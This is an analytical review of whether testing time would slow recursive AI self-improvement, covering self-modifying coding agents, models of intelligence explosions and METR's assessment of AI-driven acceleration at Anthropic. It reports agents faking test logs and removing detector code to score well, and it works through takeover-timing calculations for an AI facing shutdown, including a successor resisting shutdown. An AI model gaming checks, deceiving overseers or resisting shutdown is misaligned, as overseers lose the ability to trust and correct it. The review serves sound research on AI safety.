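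A benchmark might measure how many of 200 tasks an AI solves within an hour. It always produces a score, but the developer has to hope that the score also predicts performance on other tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The researchers who eventually built systems in the spirit of the Gödel machine dropped the requirement for proof. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had found a feasible way to build one until powerful language models became available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests changes to its code on benchmarks instead of proving that they help.

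The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The language model stays the same, but the program around it changes, including its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps. In each round, the system picks one or more agents from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. Each chosen agent looks at records of tasks it failed, proposes a change to its own code and writes a modified version of itself. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code, and discards it otherwise. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

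The archive keeps agents with mediocre scores because a change that doesn't help immediately may make a later improvement possible. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine could accept such a change only with a proof that it would eventually help.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test with problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other things, the agents developed better tools for viewing and editing files, and began to produce several solutions and choose among them.

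A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or roughly four hours and $275 per round. To save money, the system tested each new agent on a few tasks and only the promising ones on more, up to 200. At 200 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The overall gain of 30 points is far too large to be luck, but luck may explain many of the individual steps towards it.

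Some agents also scored well without doing what the researchers wanted. The language model sometimes reported running tests on its code when it hadn't, and wrote a false record showing that they had passed. Later in the same task, it treated that record as evidence that its changes worked. The researchers then tried to use the system to fix this by scoring agents on how rarely they made up the use of a tool. They detected made-up uses by checking for markers that the program inserted whenever it really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then had nothing to check, and the made-up results went unnoticed until people read the agent's changes.

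The system could produce this result because the agents were allowed to edit some of the measurement code. Keeping all of that code out of their reach would have blocked this trick, but it wouldn't have helped with a flaw in the benchmark itself, such as a task whose tests accept a wrong solution.

Several projects have since changed how such systems choose between agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. Their system therefore estimates an agent's promise from the performance of all its descendants. This is closer to what matters in recursive self-improvement, but it adds to the verification burden because a developer has to build and test descendants before judging the ancestor.

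The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in separate periods so that the standard doesn't shift constantly. Other systems remove some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's restrictions. Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026) can also edit their own self-modification procedure. Live-SWE-Agent (2025) changes its tools while working on a task, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports.

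All this is still well short of an intelligence explosion. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses Yampolskiy's distinction between systems that merely change their code, systems that get better at their tasks, and systems that get better at improving themselves. It puts almost all current self-improving systems in the second group and finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the third. Models that criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback their revisions can make the answers worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for longer, but it depended on human-written benchmarks.

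Giving up proof therefore made the loop possible, and each iteration took hours. But the developers then had no guarantee that a new agent was better outside the benchmark. They had no guarantee about its goals either, because the benchmark didn't measure them.

### Would an AI want a successor?

An AI that can't verify its successor might decide not to build one. Turchin's "parent and child" problem arises because a program that changes its own code while running may crash, so an AI would probably edit a copy of itself and start the copy on another computer. That leaves two AIs of similar power, and one of them has to switch off.

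If the parent AI tries to shut down its child, the child may resist, perhaps rightly, since it may know that it is the better version. The parent may also find reasons to keep running after the child has passed every test. Before it starts the child, the parent has to solve the same safety problems people faced when they built the parent. If the child is far more intelligent than the parent, a few tests will be enough to show this, but the child will also be harder to control. Turchin suggests that the parent could test the child in a simulation, perhaps with further simulations around it, so that the child can never be sure it has reached the real world. He adds that this would take a great deal of computing.

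Peter Salib, a law professor, goes further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People fear an AI more capable than they are because they don't know how to make sure it shares their goals. Salib argues that an AI capable of improving itself would have the same reason to fear an improved version. The new version might pursue different goals and have the power to get its way, and the old one might not survive. He thinks an AI can't count on the loyalty of a successor it can't align, though many people assume it would feel safe because the two are related.

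If Salib is right, the verification burden could slow an intelligence explosion even where no human insists on safety tests, because the AI itself would insist on checking its successor's goals, a step developers can skip. It would be cautious only until it learned how to align a successor, and an AI that is good at research might learn this soon.

Omohundro (2008) had earlier taken the opposing view, arguing in *The basic AI drives* that almost any goal-seeking system would tend to improve itself unless its designers prevented it, because a more capable system is better at reaching its goals. He also expected self-improving systems to try to make their goals explicit. Salib and Omohundro both start from an AI that cares about its goals, but they differ on whether it would expect an improved version to serve those goals.

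One reply to Salib is that an AI might improve itself in small steps that seem unlikely to affect its goals. It could write better tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, or obtain faster computers, without building a new mind. Turchin expects AIs to prefer gradual changes for this reason, and Schmidhuber's point that small rewrites are easier to prove useful supports him. But the safest steps may improve the AI least, and small risks add up here too. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of changing the AI's goals, those goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps.

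Another reply is that an AI may not care whether its goals survive. Omohundro and Salib have in mind a system with lasting goals, but a model may do whatever task it is given and have no preference about later models' goals. If a developer asks such a model to write code for its successor, it will write the code. Then only its human developers might insist on checking the successor's goals.

An AI may also fear its rivals more than its successor. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of achieving its goals if it stays as it is while a rival improves. If it improves too, its goals have a 60 per cent chance of surviving the change, and if they do, it has a 50 per cent chance of beating the rival. Improving gives it a 30 per cent chance of achieving its goals (0.6 × 0.5), so it should take the risk, despite the 40 per cent chance that its goals change. Two AIs that would both prefer to stay as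 they are could push each other into improving, as two companies can.

Finally, the AI may not get to decide whether its successor is built. Developers currently decide when to train a new model, and they don't need the old model's consent. A reluctant AI could slow things down only by refusing the work or doing it badly on purpose.

These replies make Salib's argument a weak basis for expecting a slowdown. The argument applies to an AI that has lasting goals, understands the risk, and can't yet align a successor but can stop one from being built. Such an AI may exist at some point, but an intelligence explosion could begin without one.

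### When it pays to act early

An AI that decides against improving itself is not necessarily safe. Turchin considers an AI that wants to take power from people and can either try now or improve itself first. He writes the choice as an inequality, and cites *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* by Shulman (2010) for a more detailed version. The AI does better to act without improving itself if:

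p₁ > p₂ × p₃

Here p₁ is the AI's chance of success if it acts now, p₂ is its chance of success after an improvement that works, and p₃ is the chance that the improvement doesn't ruin it, for example by making it crash or changing its goals.

Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of success if it acts now and would have an 80 per cent chance after improving, but the improvement has only a 30 per cent chance (p₃) of leaving it intact. Improving first gives it a 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or 24 per cent, chance of success, so it acts now. Improving first would be better only if p₃ were above 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent.

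Testing is a way to raise p₃, but it takes time. We can add this to Turchin's inequality by including the chance that nobody stops the AI while it is testing. Suppose that careful tests would raise p₃ to 90 per cent. If they were instant, improving first would give the AI a 72 per cent chance of success (0.8 × 0.9), and it would wait. Now suppose that people have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering its plans and shutting it down. After n months, the chance of success is:

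0.72 × 0.9ⁿ

| Months of testing | Chance of success if it tests and improves first | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | Improve first |
| 4 | 47% | Improve first |
| 8 | 31% | Improve first |
| 9 | 28% | Act now |
| 12 | 20% | Act now |

If testing takes eight months, the AI still does slightly better to test and improve itself, but at nine months it does better to act now, with its present abilities. A heavier verification burden can therefore lead the AI to attack sooner. People would then face a weaker opponent, but possibly before they expected any AI to try.

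The same pressure can lead an AI to improve itself without testing if it has almost no chance of success at its present level. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it next week, and that acting now has a 1 per cent chance of success. If an untested redesign has a 10 per cent chance of leaving it intact, and it would then have an 80 per cent chance of success, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent. This fits Turchin's expectation that an AI under threat would be the most likely to attempt a radical change.

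All these numbers are invented to show how the choice depends on the probabilities. A real AI might not know its own chances or weigh them this way. The inequality also assumes that the AI is neutral about risk, so that it values a 30 per cent chance of total success exactly 30 per cent as much as certain total success.

Turchin's inequality leaves out the possibility that the AI doesn't try to take power at all. Shulman includes it, and argues that aggression depends on how the AI values cooperation compared with a successful attack and a failed one. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one 0. If living peacefully with people is worth 0.2, a 30 per cent chance of success is enough to make an attack worthwhile. If it is worth 0.4, the AI does better to cooperate at those odds. But if the AI could quickly improve itself and raise its chance to 72 per cent, attacking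 would again be the better choice. In this case, a heavy verification burden helps to keep the peace by slowing that improvement. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible promises to treat them well, so that they have less to gain from an attack.

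## How would testing time change an intelligence explosion?

Many models of an intelligence explosion use the same equation for how fast an AI improves:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r expresses how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress.

- If r is 0, capability makes no difference to the rate, and progress follows a straight line. Below 0, progress slows down as capability rises.
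- If r is between 0 and 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate. Capability grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential.
- If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate, and capability grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest.
- If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate. The curve steepens so quickly that it reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

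Suppose capability starts at 1, k is 1, and we measure time in years. If r is ½, capability reaches 36 after ten years. If r is 1, it reaches about 22,000. If r is 2, it becomes infinite after exactly one year.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal singularity. Modellers usually assume that the equation will stop fitting reality before then, though it may describe a large part of the rise.

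Economists estimate r from two effects. Researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way, so doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2 to the power λ, where λ is at most 1. New ideas also get harder to find as technology improves, by an amount β. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling its efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers. Combining these effects gives r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

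The equation assumes that the AI improves continuously and immediately uses each gain to improve further. In practice, developers have to finish a new model before it can help them, and they may want to test it first.

### Ord's model

Ord therefore treats the loop as a series of steps. Each turn n takes a generation time Tₙ and adds some amount to the AI's capability. He proves that capability reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

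1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up to more than any limit.

If the loop has run only a finite number of times by some date, capability is still finite, however large each gain was. But if it runs infinitely many times before that date, and the gains add up without limit, capability passes every level by then.

Generation times have to shrink quickly enough to meet the first condition. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. A loop with those times never reaches a singularity, even if every turn multiplies capability by a huge factor. Ord concludes that a singularity depends much more on shortening the loop than on making larger gains each time.

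If generation time has a minimum above zero, a singularity is impossible. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, but they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades. AI may greatly shorten all of these without bringing any close to zero.

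Even if testing sets a minimum time for each round of improvement, growth can still be very fast. If each round adds a fixed amount, capability approaches a straight line. If each round adds a fixed percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible, capability approaches an exponential. If the percentage itself keeps rising, capability grows faster than any exponential, though it is still finite on any given date.

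Ord describes how an explosion might go if generation time has a floor. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again but at a much faster pace. Finally, capability levels off as it nears an upper limit, which might come from the hardware, the data or intelligence itself.

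Testing fits easily into Ord's model as part of the floor, because if a developer won't use a new AI model until it passes its tests, the testing time is part of the generation time. Ord doesn't make this claim himself, and testing is not among his examples of what might set the floor.

### A worked example

Suppose the first new generation takes six months to build, each later generation takes half as long as the one before, and each doubles the AI's capability. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of testing.

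With no testing, the building times are 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which add up to 12 months. After n generations, the time is:

12 × (1 − ½ⁿ)

However many generations there are, they all finish before month 12. This is a singularity, and it corresponds to r = 2 in the standard equation. Ord discusses a similar example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so the whole series takes four years.

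Now suppose that each generation needs a one-month test before it can start building the next. The time after n generations becomes:

12 × (1 − ½ⁿ) + n

Twelve generations take just under 12 months of building and 12 months of testing, so by month 24 capability is 2¹², or 4,096, times its starting level. Building soon takes almost no time, and capability then doubles about once a month, which is exponential growth (r = 1) instead of a singularity.

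Finally, suppose that the first test takes one month and each later test takes 25 per cent longer than the last, as it might if testing needs rise with capability. The tests take 1 + 1.25 + 1.5625 + … months, and the total after n generations is:

12 × (1 − ½ⁿ) + 4 × (1.25ⁿ − 1)

Six generations take 11.8 months to build and 11.3 months to test, or 23.1 months in total. The seventh finishes in month 27, so by month 24 capability has doubled six times, to 64 times its starting level.

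The table shows the month in which each generation is ready to use:

| Generation | Capability (start = 1) | No testing | One-month tests | Tests growing 25% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 11.3 | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 23.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 31.8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 66.2 |

To find the long-run growth with longer and longer tests, we can ignore the tiny building times of later generations. The time t is then about 8 + 4 × 1.25ⁿ months, so 1.25ⁿ = (t − 8)/4. Since 2 is 1.25 to the power 3.1 (ln 2/ln 1.25 = 0.693/0.223), capability is:

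2ⁿ = ((t − 8)/4)^3.1

Here, capability grows as a fixed power of time (a power law). In the long run, doubling the elapsed time multiplies capability by about 8.6. In the standard equation, r is about 0.68.

If testing takes longer with each generation, the loop speeds up before it slows down. The first four generations take 7, 4.3, 3.1 and 2.7 months, because building time falls faster than testing time rises. After that, the growth in testing time outweighs the savings in building time, and the tenth generation takes about 7.5 months, longer than the first. So even a steeply growing verification burden does little to slow the start of the explosion. It delays a sixteenfold gain by less than six months, but a 4,096-fold gain by four and a half years. If the dangerous level of capability lies near the start, most of the slowdown comes after AI has reached it.

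The shape of these curves depends partly on how we measure capability. Ord points out that progress in computer chess has been roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, if we counted each doubling in the example as one point, the AI with one-month tests would improve linearly, by one point a month. It would still not reach a singularity, because a quantity that is finite on one of these scales is finite on the other. The conclusion that a minimum testing time prevents a singularity is therefore more reliable than the labels "exponential" and "power law".

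### Amdahl's law

Even when testing takes a constant amount of time, it limits how much faster the loop can go. Computer scientists calculate limits of this kind with Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job never speeds up and the rest becomes m times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1/(s + (1 − s)/m)

Suppose a loop takes ten months, eight for building and two for checking. If AI makes building ten times as fast, the loop takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 months, so it runs 3.6 times as fast. If building becomes 100 times as fast, the loop takes 2.08 months and runs 4.8 times as fast. Even if building took no time, the loop would still take two months, so it can never run more than five times as fast.

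In the worked example, the one-month test takes up a seventh of the first loop, so the loop can run at most seven times as fast. If tests get 25 per cent longer with each generation, the fastest generation takes 2.7 months, which is only 2.6 times as fast as the first.

Amdahl's law also implies that the temptation to cut testing grows as AI speeds up building. When the loop takes ten months, halving the checking time saves one month. Once building is 100 times as fast, checking takes up 96 per cent of the loop, and halving it cuts the loop from 2.08 months to 1.08. A developer that does half the checks can then move almost twice as fast, so it will pull ahead of its rivals much more quickly than it could have before.

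A fivefold limit would still allow very fast progress. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. A tenfold speedup in AI progress would bring a decade of progress at today's pace every year, and a fivefold speedup would bring five years' worth. The law also limits only how often the loop repeats, so a developer could still look for larger gains from each cycle.

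### Ways around the delay

The worked example assumes that a developer tests every generation, waits for the result, and never gets faster at testing. Each of these assumptions may be wrong.

A developer could build the next model while it tests the current one. If it never waited for results and had enough computers to test several models at once, the one-month tests wouldn't slow it down. It would finish building by month 12 and get the last results by month 13. But it would be using untested models to build their successors. The third generation, for example, is ready after 10.5 months, and its results arrive a month later. By then the fourth generation is finished and the fifth is partly built, so if the third fails, the developer may have to throw away all three.

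A more cautious developer might let an untested model build its successor only if the model's own parent had passed. Testing would still limit the pace, but the developer could complete about two generations a month in the long run, instead of one.

Another way to save time is to test only some generations. If a developer tests every fourth one, and each test still takes a month, the developer completes 48 generations instead of 12 by month 24. But capability then rises sixteenfold between tests, so each result gives less reassurance about the models that follow. If the developer tests only generations 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the number of finished generations roughly doubles every month, and capability grows faster than any exponential. But it never reaches a singularity, because the total time spent on tests grows without limit.

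Developers also run loops of different lengths at the same time. While they wait a month for the results on a new model, they can improve the tools around the old one in hours, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to speed up some parts of AI research more than others in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think the largest boosts may come where verification takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and smaller ones where it takes many, such as designing new model architectures.

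They expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", periods of rapid progress that end when the improved part no longer limits the system. Suppose a model has two processes that each use half of its computing power. If AI reduces one process's share to almost nothing, the model needs about half as much computing power, but further work on that process won't help. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process. An expensive test can therefore slow one kind of research while others advance quickly for a time.

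AI may also speed up testing itself. The outcome turns out to be very sensitive to this:

| Change in testing time per generation | Generations done by month 24 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | No limit | Singularity at month 14 |
| Falls by 10% | No limit | Singularity at month 22 |
| Stays the same | 12 | Exponential |
| Rises by 10% | 8 | Power law, exponent 7.3 |
| Rises by 25% | 6 | Power law, exponent 3.1 |
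| Doubles | 3 | Straight line |

If testing time falls by 10 per cent each generation, the tests take 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 months altogether, and the singularity returns at month 22. If testing time rises by 10 per cent each generation, there is no singularity. Nobody can measure testing time accurately enough to tell such cases apart in advance. But testing time can't fall by 10 per cent forever, because some failures take weeks to appear and some experiments take a fixed amount of time.

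Building time can't halve forever either. If it never falls below one month, there is no singularity even without testing, and the developer completes 16 generations by month 24. If each generation also needs a one-month test, the developer completes eight. In this more realistic case, testing halves the long-run pace but doesn't change the kind of growth. If training a model always took three months and testing took two weeks, testing would take up only a seventh of the time per generation. How much testing matters therefore depends on how far developers can shorten everything else.

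### Other proposed brakes

Testing might slow an intelligence explosion by making each round of AI improvement take longer. Most other things that might slow it make each round less productive. Developers can also choose to test less, whereas they don't control how hard new ideas are to find.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that resistance may rise too. If both rise in proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off and growth approaches linear. The same thing happens in the worked example if testing time doubles whenever capability doubles.

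Benthall thinks resistance will rise because an AI can't improve its predictions indefinitely by rewriting itself. Its calculations can't get better than perfect, and its speed can't exceed what its hardware allows. For further gains it needs better hardware or more data, both of which it has to get from the outside world. These limits are real, but he doesn't show that they are close. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

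A shortage of data may also be partly a problem of verification. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI can write many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers are verified as correct, and use them to train its successor. This works because checking an answer is easier than finding it. In fields where nobody can easily check answers, an AI can't produce reliable training data this way.

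In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will become central to building AI, but that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. One reason he gives is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that scores better may also be no more useful to its users. Lambert expects diminishing returns from extra agents too, because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. He applies Amdahl's law here, arguing that a researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but that few people could think of useful tasks for 300 every day. He also expects people to keep arguing over who gets the computing power. His case rests mostly on experience of training models, and he doesn't estimate how much friction will slow progress.

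Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the whole loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no increase in computing power or human researchers. As their measure of capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Their rough estimates are that:

- increasing research effort by some percentage eventually improves algorithms by about the same percentage
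- improving algorithms by 1 per cent raises the index by about 0.065 points.

Suppose gaining one point on the index makes AI research x per cent more productive. Algorithms eventually improve by x per cent as a result, which raises the index by another 0.065 × x points. The loop sustains itself if this second gain is more than one point, so x must exceed 1/0.065, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that x has been around 9 per cent since coding agents became available. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another point, and the acceleration fades. On these figures, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

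Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks an intelligence explosion is much further away. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to cause one. He expects rapid progress in fields where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics, but thinks runaway growth would take a major conceptual breakthrough. The large gap between his estimate and Cunningham and colleagues' shows how uncertain these figures are. Cunningham and colleagues think the boost from AI has been rising recently. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites against Naam's case.

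Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the loop may well be strong enough. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they imagine AI researchers that write papers, where each advance lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two months. If each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress gradually slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress reaches a singularity after eight months.

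To judge which case is more realistic, Eth and Davidson estimate how many times AI software doubles in capability whenever total research effort doubles. They call this number r, but it is not the r in the standard growth equation. Progress accelerates if it is above 1. Their best guess is between 0.5 and 2 if the number of computers stays fixed, a range that includes both outcomes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a singularity within six years in a simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

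Testing could slow the loop even if Eth and Davidson have correctly estimated how hard it is to find improvements. Adding a one-month test to each doubling in their eight-month example would remove the singularity, and progress would settle at about one doubling a month. They don't discuss delays from testing, but they do consider delays from training, which can take months for each new model. They think training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers could use some of their gains to train faster. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut training time to a third and still train a model with ten times the effective computing power.

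The same reply might work for testing, if developers used some of their gains to test faster. Eth and Davidson write that it may be enough for each training run to be somewhat faster than the last, but Ord's theorem shows that this isn't always enough. If runs take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, each is shorter than the last, but their total time is infinite. The total would be finite if the runs shrank only slightly faster, for instance if the nth run took 1/n^1.01 of a year instead of 1/n. A singularity would require total training time and total testing time to both be finite.

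A very large acceleration would be possible even without an intelligence explosion. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and another economist who worked with his model write that they don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

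## Is checking already the slow step in AI research?

Amdahl's law implies that if researchers already spent most of their time checking results, AI could make coding far faster without making models improve much faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available evidence on whether this is happening, because METR could compare how much the company uses AI with how fast its models improve.

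### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined hours equalled those of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 members of staff and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power, headcount, and how much code people were producing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

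METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

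The result depends a good deal on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave only 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

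METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

New research ideas can also speed up progress, whoever has them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

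METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR didn't list human checking separately, though a shortage of good checkers could show up as slower progress on algorithms. The finding is evidence that checking won't stop the loop within a year, but it doesn't show how much faster the loop would run if checking took no time.

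A more serious limitation for this question is that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify. Infobae reports that METR warns the index may therefore overstate real improvement. The index could keep rising quickly even if AI made no progress on work that only an expert can judge.

### Redactions and replies

Outsiders have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts, from the full report of about 100 pages. That analysis would help most in judging whether checking slows research.

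Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the day METR published its report. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis in the coming weeks.

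Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. thezvi would also have preferred fewer redactions and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, but thinks METR's unpublished case is stronger than the published one. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to put it together.

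Anthropic's own public account had been more cautious. According to Brinsa, the public version of its August risk report put the speedup from AI below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 but acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

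An outside check can fall behind AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date. Between August and October, before the review came out, Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to The Indian Express.

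### From faster staff to faster models

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

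Suppose, though, that the employees are right, and that AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If research as a whole runs only twice as fast, Amdahl's law gives the share s that has not sped up:

1/(s + (1 − s)/12) = 2, so s ≈ 0.45

About 45 per cent of the original working time would have gone on tasks that AI has not sped up. Because everything else now takes less time, those tasks would fill about 91 per cent of the time that remains. They might include checking, but they might equally be training runs, meetings or waiting for computers. The calculation also assumes that twice as much research brings twice as much progress. If returns diminish, that would explain part of the gap between 12 and 2 without any slow step.

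METR had already criticised this kind of survey in a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, arguing that the company's survey of its staff provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). The problems included the sample and the wording of the questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

Controlled experiments should be more reliable, but the spread of AI has made them harder to run as well. METR (2026) reported this problem in a February update on its second study of how AI affects programmers' productivity, for which it had recruited 57 developers at $50 an hour. The developers and tasks that benefit most from AI may be the ones that drop out, in which case the study would underestimate the speedup. METR is redesigning the study for this reason.

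Counting lines of code measures output without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI coding agents. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

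Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, nevertheless concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Other METR staff disagree. To see how eight times the code might become a smaller gain in research, take a formula that economists often use, in which output is proportional to:

codeᵃ × (other work)¹⁻ᵃ

Here a measures how much coding matters. If a is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If a is one third, output doubles.

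Kwa assumes that each line of new code is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025, which a reviewer has to check. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code does only four times as much work, and the gain when a is one half falls from 2.8 to 2. Kwa also notes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, checked his mathematics but no second person did.

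### Where work waits for people

When AI writes more code, the most obvious place for a queue to form is code review, where one programmer reads another's changes before merging them. In July 2026, He et al. studied review at a firm with 802 developers. They found that merge rates stayed flat, as did the rates at which developers later reverted, or undid, changes.

The flat revert rate is some evidence that reviewers were not letting more bad code through. But developers revert a change only when they notice a fault in it, and a subtle fault may stay in the code for years. The two rates also don't measure how long a change waits for a reviewer or how tired the reviewer is. A team can keep its standards steady for a while by spending more time on review, and neither rate will show that extra time.

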